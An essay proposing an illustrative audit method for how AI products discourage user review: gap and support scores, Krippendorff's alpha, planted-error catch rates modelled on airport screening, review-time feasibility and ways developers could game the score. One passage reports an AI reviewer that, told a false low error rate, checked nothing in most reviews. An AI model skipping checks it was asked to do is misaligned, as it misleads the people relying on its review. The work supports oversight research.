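No accepted standard appears to score how far an AI product discourages the checking its developer asks for. The closest is a car-testing protocol, *Assisted Driving* (2026), from Euro NCAP, the organisation behind Europe's car-safety stars. It gives up to 100 points for how well a driver-assistance system keeps the driver engaged. Of these, 25 depend on what the carmaker tells people, with ten for the system's name and five each for marketing, a quick-start guide and the handbook. The other 75 depend on the car, including its status display and how it monitors the driver.

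The rules are simple enough for two testers to apply in the same way. A name that contains "assist" earns ten points, a neutral name earns five, and a name that contains "auto" or "pilot" earns none. A carmaker loses all five marketing points if even one advert implies too much automation.

Euro NCAP separately scores how much help the system gives, then counts only the lower of that score and the engagement score. A carmaker therefore can't make up for poor driver engagement with excellent steering. The European Transport Safety Council's *Euro NCAP launches ratings for advanced driver assistance systems* reports that the first ratings put Tesla's Model 3 at "moderate" and that Euro NCAP criticised its marketing as misleading. But counting only the lower score can also mean that a misleading name has no effect on the result. If a car lost only the ten points for its name, it would score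 90 for engagement, and if its assistance scored 85, the result would be 85 with or without the lost points.

Euro NCAP can test every car against the same requirement, that the driver must always supervise. AI developers each write their own requirements, and the standards bodies that might impose a common one are still drafting. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards institute's edition of a draft European standard on human oversight, has clauses on reaction time, overload and testing for automation bias, but none of its headings mentions scoring, marketing or default settings. The public could comment on it until 7 October 2026, according to DIN. An international draft, listed in DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), offers guidance. Gaube and colleagues provide a template for auditors and regulators, but it collects written descriptions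 of who oversees a system and how, not points.

The term "oversight gap" isn't settled either. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) uses it for the difference between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it gets, which is closer to a measure of safety than of consistency.

The scoring method below is an illustration that combines elements of published methods, such as Euro NCAP's points system, scorecards of company promises and the tests airports give baggage screeners. Its weights are judgements, and other auditors might reasonably choose different ones.

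### Calculating the gap and the support

An auditor works through five steps:

1. List the developer's stated requirements and give each a severity, *s*. A skipped check scores 1 if it would cause a nuisance, 2 if it would cost significant time or money, and 3 if it could injure someone or do damage that nobody can undo.
2. List the touchpoints and give each an exposure, *w*, which is the share of sessions in which users meet it. A default that applies in every session has an exposure of 1.
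3. Give each pair of requirement and touchpoint a code, *c*, from −2 to +2.
4. Have a second person code every pair without seeing the first person's codes.
5. Record the date and version of every text and screen.

The table shows the codes for the requirement "review every change before you use it".

| Code | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | Enforces the check | The user can't publish a change without opening it |
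| +1 | Encourages it | A footer reminds the user to review changes |
| 0 | Silent | The billing page doesn't mention review |
| −1 | Discourages it | An advert promises "effortless" results |
| −2 | Contradicts it | The default accepts changes without showing them |

A product earns +2 only if it forces the check itself, so the typed signature in Axon's Draft One would earn +1.

The auditor then calculates two scores:

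Gap = sum of *s·w*·max(0, −*c*) ÷ sum of 2·*s·w*

Support = sum of *s·w*·max(0, *c*) ÷ sum of 2·*s·w*

The expression max(0, −*c*) turns −2 into 2, −1 into 1, and every other code into 0. The denominator is the total the product would reach if every touchpoint fully contradicted every requirement, so each score runs from 0 to 1.

Consider an invented coding agent with one requirement, of severity 3, and four touchpoints:

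| Touchpoint | Exposure | Code | Adds to gap | Adds to support | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help page | 0.02 | +1 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Automatic-accept default | 1.0 | −2 | 6.00 | 0 | 6.00 |
| Footer warning | 1.0 | +1 | 0 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| Advert | 0.3 | −1 | 0.90 | 0 | 1.80 |
| Total | | | 6.90 | 3.06 | 13.92 |

The gap is 6.90 ÷ 13.92, or about 0.50, and the support is 3.06 ÷ 13.92, or about 0.22. The help page adds almost nothing because users open it in one in 50 sessions, even though it may be the only place where the developer explains how to review a change.

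Severity has no effect in this example because it cancels out when there is only one requirement. Suppose the developer also asks users to check the spelling of file names, with a severity of 1, and the footer encourages this but the other touchpoints don't mention it. The combined gap is then 0.37. It would be 0.25 if both requirements had the same severity, so the weights only partly prevent a trivial requirement from offsetting the gap on a serious one.

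### Changing the weights

Exposure is usually the least certain number, so an auditor should try several values:

| Assumption | Gap | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Nobody sees the advert | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Every user sees the advert | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Half of sessions run with the default switched off | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Users notice the footer in one session out of five | 0.76 | 0.07 |

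The advert hardly changes the gap because the gap is an average. A code of −1 is half of the worst possible code, so adding it to a product that already scores about 0.50 barely changes the average. An auditor who wants to know whether an advert is a problem has to look at the advert's own row.

The footer matters much more. The gap is 0.50 if exposure means that the warning is on the screen, and 0.76 if it means that users notice the warning. Presence on the screen is easier to verify, so it makes sense to use that for the main score and publish the other figure next to it.

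### Why the two scores stay separate

Subtracting the gap from the support would give a single number, −0.28 in the example, but it could also give very different products the same score. Suppose one product never mentions review, so its gap and support are both zero. Another accepts every change automatically, then blocks publication until the user has opened each one. With an exposure of 1 for both features, its gap and support are both 0.50. Both products would have a net score of zero, although the first has no safeguards and the second has a strong safeguard working against a bad default.

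In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on their eight promises to the US government about safety, security and public trust. They divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken word for word from the original text, and judged them using only documents the companies had published. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

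Because the promises were vague, the researchers gave credit for a constructive step even when the company's other conduct contradicted it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. This method produces a support score without a gap score. The choice was defensible for a first survey, and the researchers disclosed it, but a reader who saw only Meta's total would not learn about the conflict.

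### Measuring whether coders agree

Two of that study's authors independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They gave the same score in 363 cases, or 75.6%. About 53% of the final scores were positive, and two people assigning points at random at that rate would agree in about half of all cases. The coders therefore got only roughly halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

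*Krippendorff's alpha* corrects for chance agreement and can also account for how far apart two codes are. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. For codes from −2 to +2, the squared difference is a suitable measure of disagreement. A disagreement between −2 and +1 then counts nine times as much as one between −1 and 0.

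Suppose two coders judge ten pairs and give these codes:

| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coder | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | +2 | 0 | +1 |
| Second coder | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 | +1 |

They differ by one point on pairs 6 and 8, so the average squared difference is 2 ÷ 10, or 0.20. To find the disagreement expected by chance, the auditor pools all 20 codes and averages the squared difference between every two of them, which gives 2.29. Alpha is 1 − 0.20 ÷ 2.29, or 0.91.

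If the coders had instead given −2 and +1 to pair 6, and +2 and −1 to pair 8, they would still have agreed on eight pairs out of ten. But alpha would have fallen to 0.34, because they would have disagreed about whether two touchpoints help or harm. By a common convention, researchers rely on results with an alpha of at least 0.8, treat those between about 0.67 and 0.8 as tentative, and reject anything lower.

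A low alpha usually means the coding rules are unclear, and the auditor should rewrite them and code a fresh sample. The auditor should publish the alpha calculated before the coders discuss their differences. Wang and colleagues also recorded a source and a quotation for every score, so a company can dispute one score without rejecting the whole exercise.

Severity ratings also need two coders. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk and label 125 actions by coding agents. The reviewers agreed only moderately (0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, another measure that corrects for chance). The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. People might agree more or less than these simulated reviewers, but the result is a good reason to recalculate the gap using each coder's severity ratings.

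### First check: planted errors

The gap and support describe only a product's messages and settings. To measure whether anyone checks, the auditor needs a catch rate.

For years, airports have measured how often screeners catch threats during ordinary work. Their X-ray systems add pictures of bombs, guns and knives to the images of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags and record whether the screener reports them. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1,199,838 of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. After about 100 tests per person, the scores reached a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores between screeners reflected real differences and the rest was chance. This held only if the pictures were hard enough that screeners missed more than a tenth of them.

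A reliability of 0.7 is enough to compare groups. If someone could lose their job over a score, Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. By the formula they use, reaching 0.8 would take about 170 tests per person, and reaching 0.9 would take about 390. An audit of a product needs far fewer tests per person because only the group's average matters. If 400 users each see one planted error and half of them catch it, the margin of error is about five percentage points.

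The airport method has two weaknesses that an auditor of AI products can avoid. This version records only hits and misses on bags with a planted threat, so it can't produce the false-alarm rate that should accompany any catch rate. Airports also choose and place the threats at random, and some of the resulting images look artificial. In earlier research that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners thought about a third of the images looked unrealistic.

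Someone also has to choose the errors, and a developer that chose its own could pick obvious ones, like the squirrels in Draft One. The UK government avoids this problem in aviation by approving a standard set of fictional threats, listed in the Department for Transport's *Threat image projection library*. An independent body could keep similar libraries of wrong doses, false quotations and destructive commands. It would have to replace some of the errors regularly, or developers would learn to catch those particular ones. The airport in Buser and colleagues' study replaced at least a tenth of its images each year.

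A score should report the catch rate for omissions separately from the rate for other errors. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best reviewer caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that none of them caught were places where Litvak had deleted information. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) explains why omissions are hard to catch, using legal drafts as its example. A lawyer can look up an invented citation, but nothing on the page points to a missing precedent, so the lawyer can find it only by repeating the research that the tool was supposed to do.

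Auditors can also use catch rates to test the gap score. Buser and colleagues checked their measure against nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security, and found that screeners' scores predicted the results. An auditor could similarly calculate the gap for a range of products, plant comparable errors in each, and see whether users catch fewer errors where the gap is larger. If the true correlation were −0.5, the auditor would need about 29 products for an 80% chance of detecting it. Nobody has tested the gap score this way, so for now a gap of 0.50 only summarizes coded contradictions and can't be used to forecast how many errors users will miss.

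### Second check: whether users have time to review

A developer can ask users to review a product's output while making promises that leave them no time to do so. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) imagines two analysts who each use AI to write a short brief with figures from company filings, a task that takes 90 minutes by hand. The first analyst checks the draft against the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The second reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six minutes.

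Suppose a developer advertised the second analyst's time of six minutes while telling users to check every figure. The promised saving is 84 minutes and the check takes 28, so the feasibility ratio is 28 ÷ 84, or 0.33. A ratio of 1 or more would mean that the required review takes at least as long as the tool saves. Here the tool is still worth having, since a careful user saves 56 minutes, but that user needs 34 minutes instead of the advertised six. An auditor should therefore report both the ratio and whether the advertised time includes the review.

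Lijo applies similar arithmetic to GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional tasks. OpenAI announced that leading models could complete these tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. The experts took 404 minutes on average, GPT-5 needed about 4.5 minutes to produce a draft, and an expert needed 109 minutes to review it. Someone who reviewed every draft could therefore work at most 3.6 times faster (404 ÷ 113.5), even if no draft needed correction. If a newer model produced perfect drafts instantly, the time needed to review them would still limit the speedup to 3.7 times.

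Someone who has time to review one output properly may not have time to review every output that way. If an agent lets a programmer produce twelve changes a day and each takes half an hour to review properly, the reviews take six hours. When the load per reviewer doubled at the software company that He and colleagues studied, the typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. An auditor should multiply the time for one review by the number of outputs the product encourages.

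Developers can improve the ratio by making outputs easier to check. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested four models on six kinds of document work common in financial firms, and calculated how much of the output a person would have to review to keep errors to 1%. When the tool didn't indicate its confidence, the reviewer had to check everything. When it cited its sources and stated its confidence, the reviewer could check the least certain answers first and stop after 49% of the output. This kept errors within the limit on new cases in 17 of 20 setups. Most of the documents were artificial and tidier than real ones, so the saving is probably smaller in practice.

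The two checks can be combined. Lijo divides the time a tool saves by the extra errors it lets through. A tool that saves 18 minutes a task and lets through three more errors per 100 tasks is worthwhile only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to put right (18 ÷ 0.03). He applies this to an experiment in which consultants used GPT-4 on a task chosen because the model was bad at it. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes, and 84.5% of them reached the right answer. Those given GPT-4 and an introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes, but only 60.0% reached the right answer. The tool was therefore worth using only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to put right. Buyers can compare that threshold with the time their own errors take to fix, which they can't do with the gap or the catch rate alone.

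### How developers could game the score

Any published score gives developers a reason to raise the number without improving the product. The formula above has at least four weaknesses that would let them do this, and a developer could benefit from some of them unintentionally.

**Deleting the requirement.** In the example with two requirements, the gap is 0.37. If the developer deletes the serious one, the gap falls to zero, even though the default still accepts every change. If it deletes both, the formula divides zero by zero. An auditor should report this as "no requirement", never as a perfect score. Wang and colleagues' scorecard shows the risk. In it, 14 of the 16 companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, in many cases because they made no models that generate them.

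The main remedy is to publish a second score based on the strictest requirement of the past year. That score would still include the sentence on user responsibility from Claude Code's security page even if Anthropic deleted it. Sometimes a deletion is justified because the check is no longer needed, and a developer can offer evidence for that. In one of Lijo's examples, an error takes five minutes to find and ten to repair, and wastes ten hours if everyone misses it. Checking is then not worthwhile if fewer than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below that threshold, someone would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors.

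The law can also set a minimum requirement that a developer can't delete, as the EU AI Act will for the high-risk systems that Laux and Ruschemeier discuss.

If the developer in the original example adds two more reminders to every screen and nobody reads them, the support score rises from 0.22 to 0.35. The gap also falls, from 0.50 to 0.27, because each new touchpoint increases the formula's denominator. Adding reminders can therefore still lower the gap even when the two scores are kept separate.

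To stop developers from raising their score by repeating warnings, the auditor can fix the list of touchpoints in advance, with one entry each for the name, sign-up page, default, approval screen, output screen, help page and main advert. Three reminders on the output screen would then count once. The auditor should also report the worst code that most users encounter. If that code is −2, adding warnings does not change it. Reporting the worst code borrows from Euro NCAP's rule that one misleading advert loses all the marketing points.

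Even a reader who understands a warning may not act on it. Lijo had an AI model review drafts of company briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure, but told it that only 3% did. The model checked nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs still had a wrong figure at the end. When it knew the true rate, no wrong figures remained. When Lijo added an instruction to treat claims about past accuracy as unverified, the model described the 3% figure as unverified but still checked nothing in 26 of 40 reviews. People may behave differently, but an auditor could run the same test on them by showing one group a product's advertised accuracy and another group its measured accuracy.

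A developer that lists ten specific requirements gives an auditor many more chances to find a contradiction than one that says only "use with care", so the score could penalize the more careful company and encourage lawyers to make every instruction vague. Wang and colleagues, whose coders disagreed partly because of ambiguous wording, recommend that commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company has met it.

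A developer with vague requirements would score well against its own documents. One remedy is to also score every product of the same type against a common list, where that developer would score badly. For coding agents, the list might include reviewing deletions, changes to production systems and access to passwords. The auditor can also publish the share of each developer's requirements that are testable, which gives developers credit for writing precisely even when their products fall short.

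A product that asks users to approve every action could score +2 throughout while teaching them to click without reading. In a simulation, Turan assumed that a reviewer is fully reliable for the first 25 requests and then gradually tires. When the system asked about every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it asked about 64% of actions. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumption about tiredness, but the assumption is consistent with the decline Anthropic measured among its testers.

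An approval screen should therefore get +1 until the developer shows that users catch planted errors on it. The auditor should also report how many requests a typical session contains. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes another test, which compares how often reviewers overrule a system with how often the system is wrong. If 5% of a tool's outputs contain mistakes and a reviewer has approved 1,000 in a row, the reviewer has almost certainly approved some mistakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of the cases where the reviewer agreed with the system, and having reviewers give reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing. Written reasons take time, so an auditor who asks for them should recalculate the feasibility ratio.

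### Who can measure what

Outsiders can complete most of the coding but have to estimate the numbers that matter most for behaviour.

| Part of the audit | Outsiders | Regulators | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements and dates | Public pages and archived copies | Also private instructions to customers, if the law lets them demand these | Every version |
| Touchpoint codes | The versions they can open | Also settings that only administrators see, on the same condition | Every version, including A/B tests |
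| Exposure | Estimates from surveys and test accounts | Company records | Usage logs |
| Catch rate | Recruited testers on invented tasks | Tests they run or order | Planted errors in real work |
| Review time | Timed testers | Company records and timed tests | Logs, though an open window doesn't prove that anyone is reading |

Wang and colleagues' scorecard shows how a lack of access can distort a result. A zero meant that they had found no adequate public evidence, so a company that kept its promise privately scored the same as one that broke it. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero for protecting their models from theft, where secrecy may be sensible. An oversight audit should mark such items "unknown" and show the lowest and highest scores they could produce. In the coding-agent example, an outsider who couldn't establish the default would have to report the gap as a range from 0.06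 (if the default enforced review) to 0.50. Reporting the range also shows readers which fact the developer should disclose.

Outsiders can sometimes measure how often people actually check work. Hospitals, banks and police departments keep no public record of this, but open-source programmers work in public. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* used between 54,000 and 162,000 completed code changes per quarter to calculate the share that had a formal review by a second person. For changes without signs of AI use, that share stayed at about 80% throughout.

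Developers have the best data and the strongest interest in a good result. They can run a catch-rate test on real users within weeks, but they can also choose the errors, the users and the period, and decide not to publish. Euro NCAP handles a similar conflict of interest by letting carmakers check that the laboratory has set up the car properly but forbidding them to change anything that would influence the test. Euro NCAP settles any disagreement between a carmaker and the laboratory. An AI developer could similarly supply the usage logs and a test version of its product, while an independent auditor could choose the errors, keep them secret until the test and publish the counts whatever the result.
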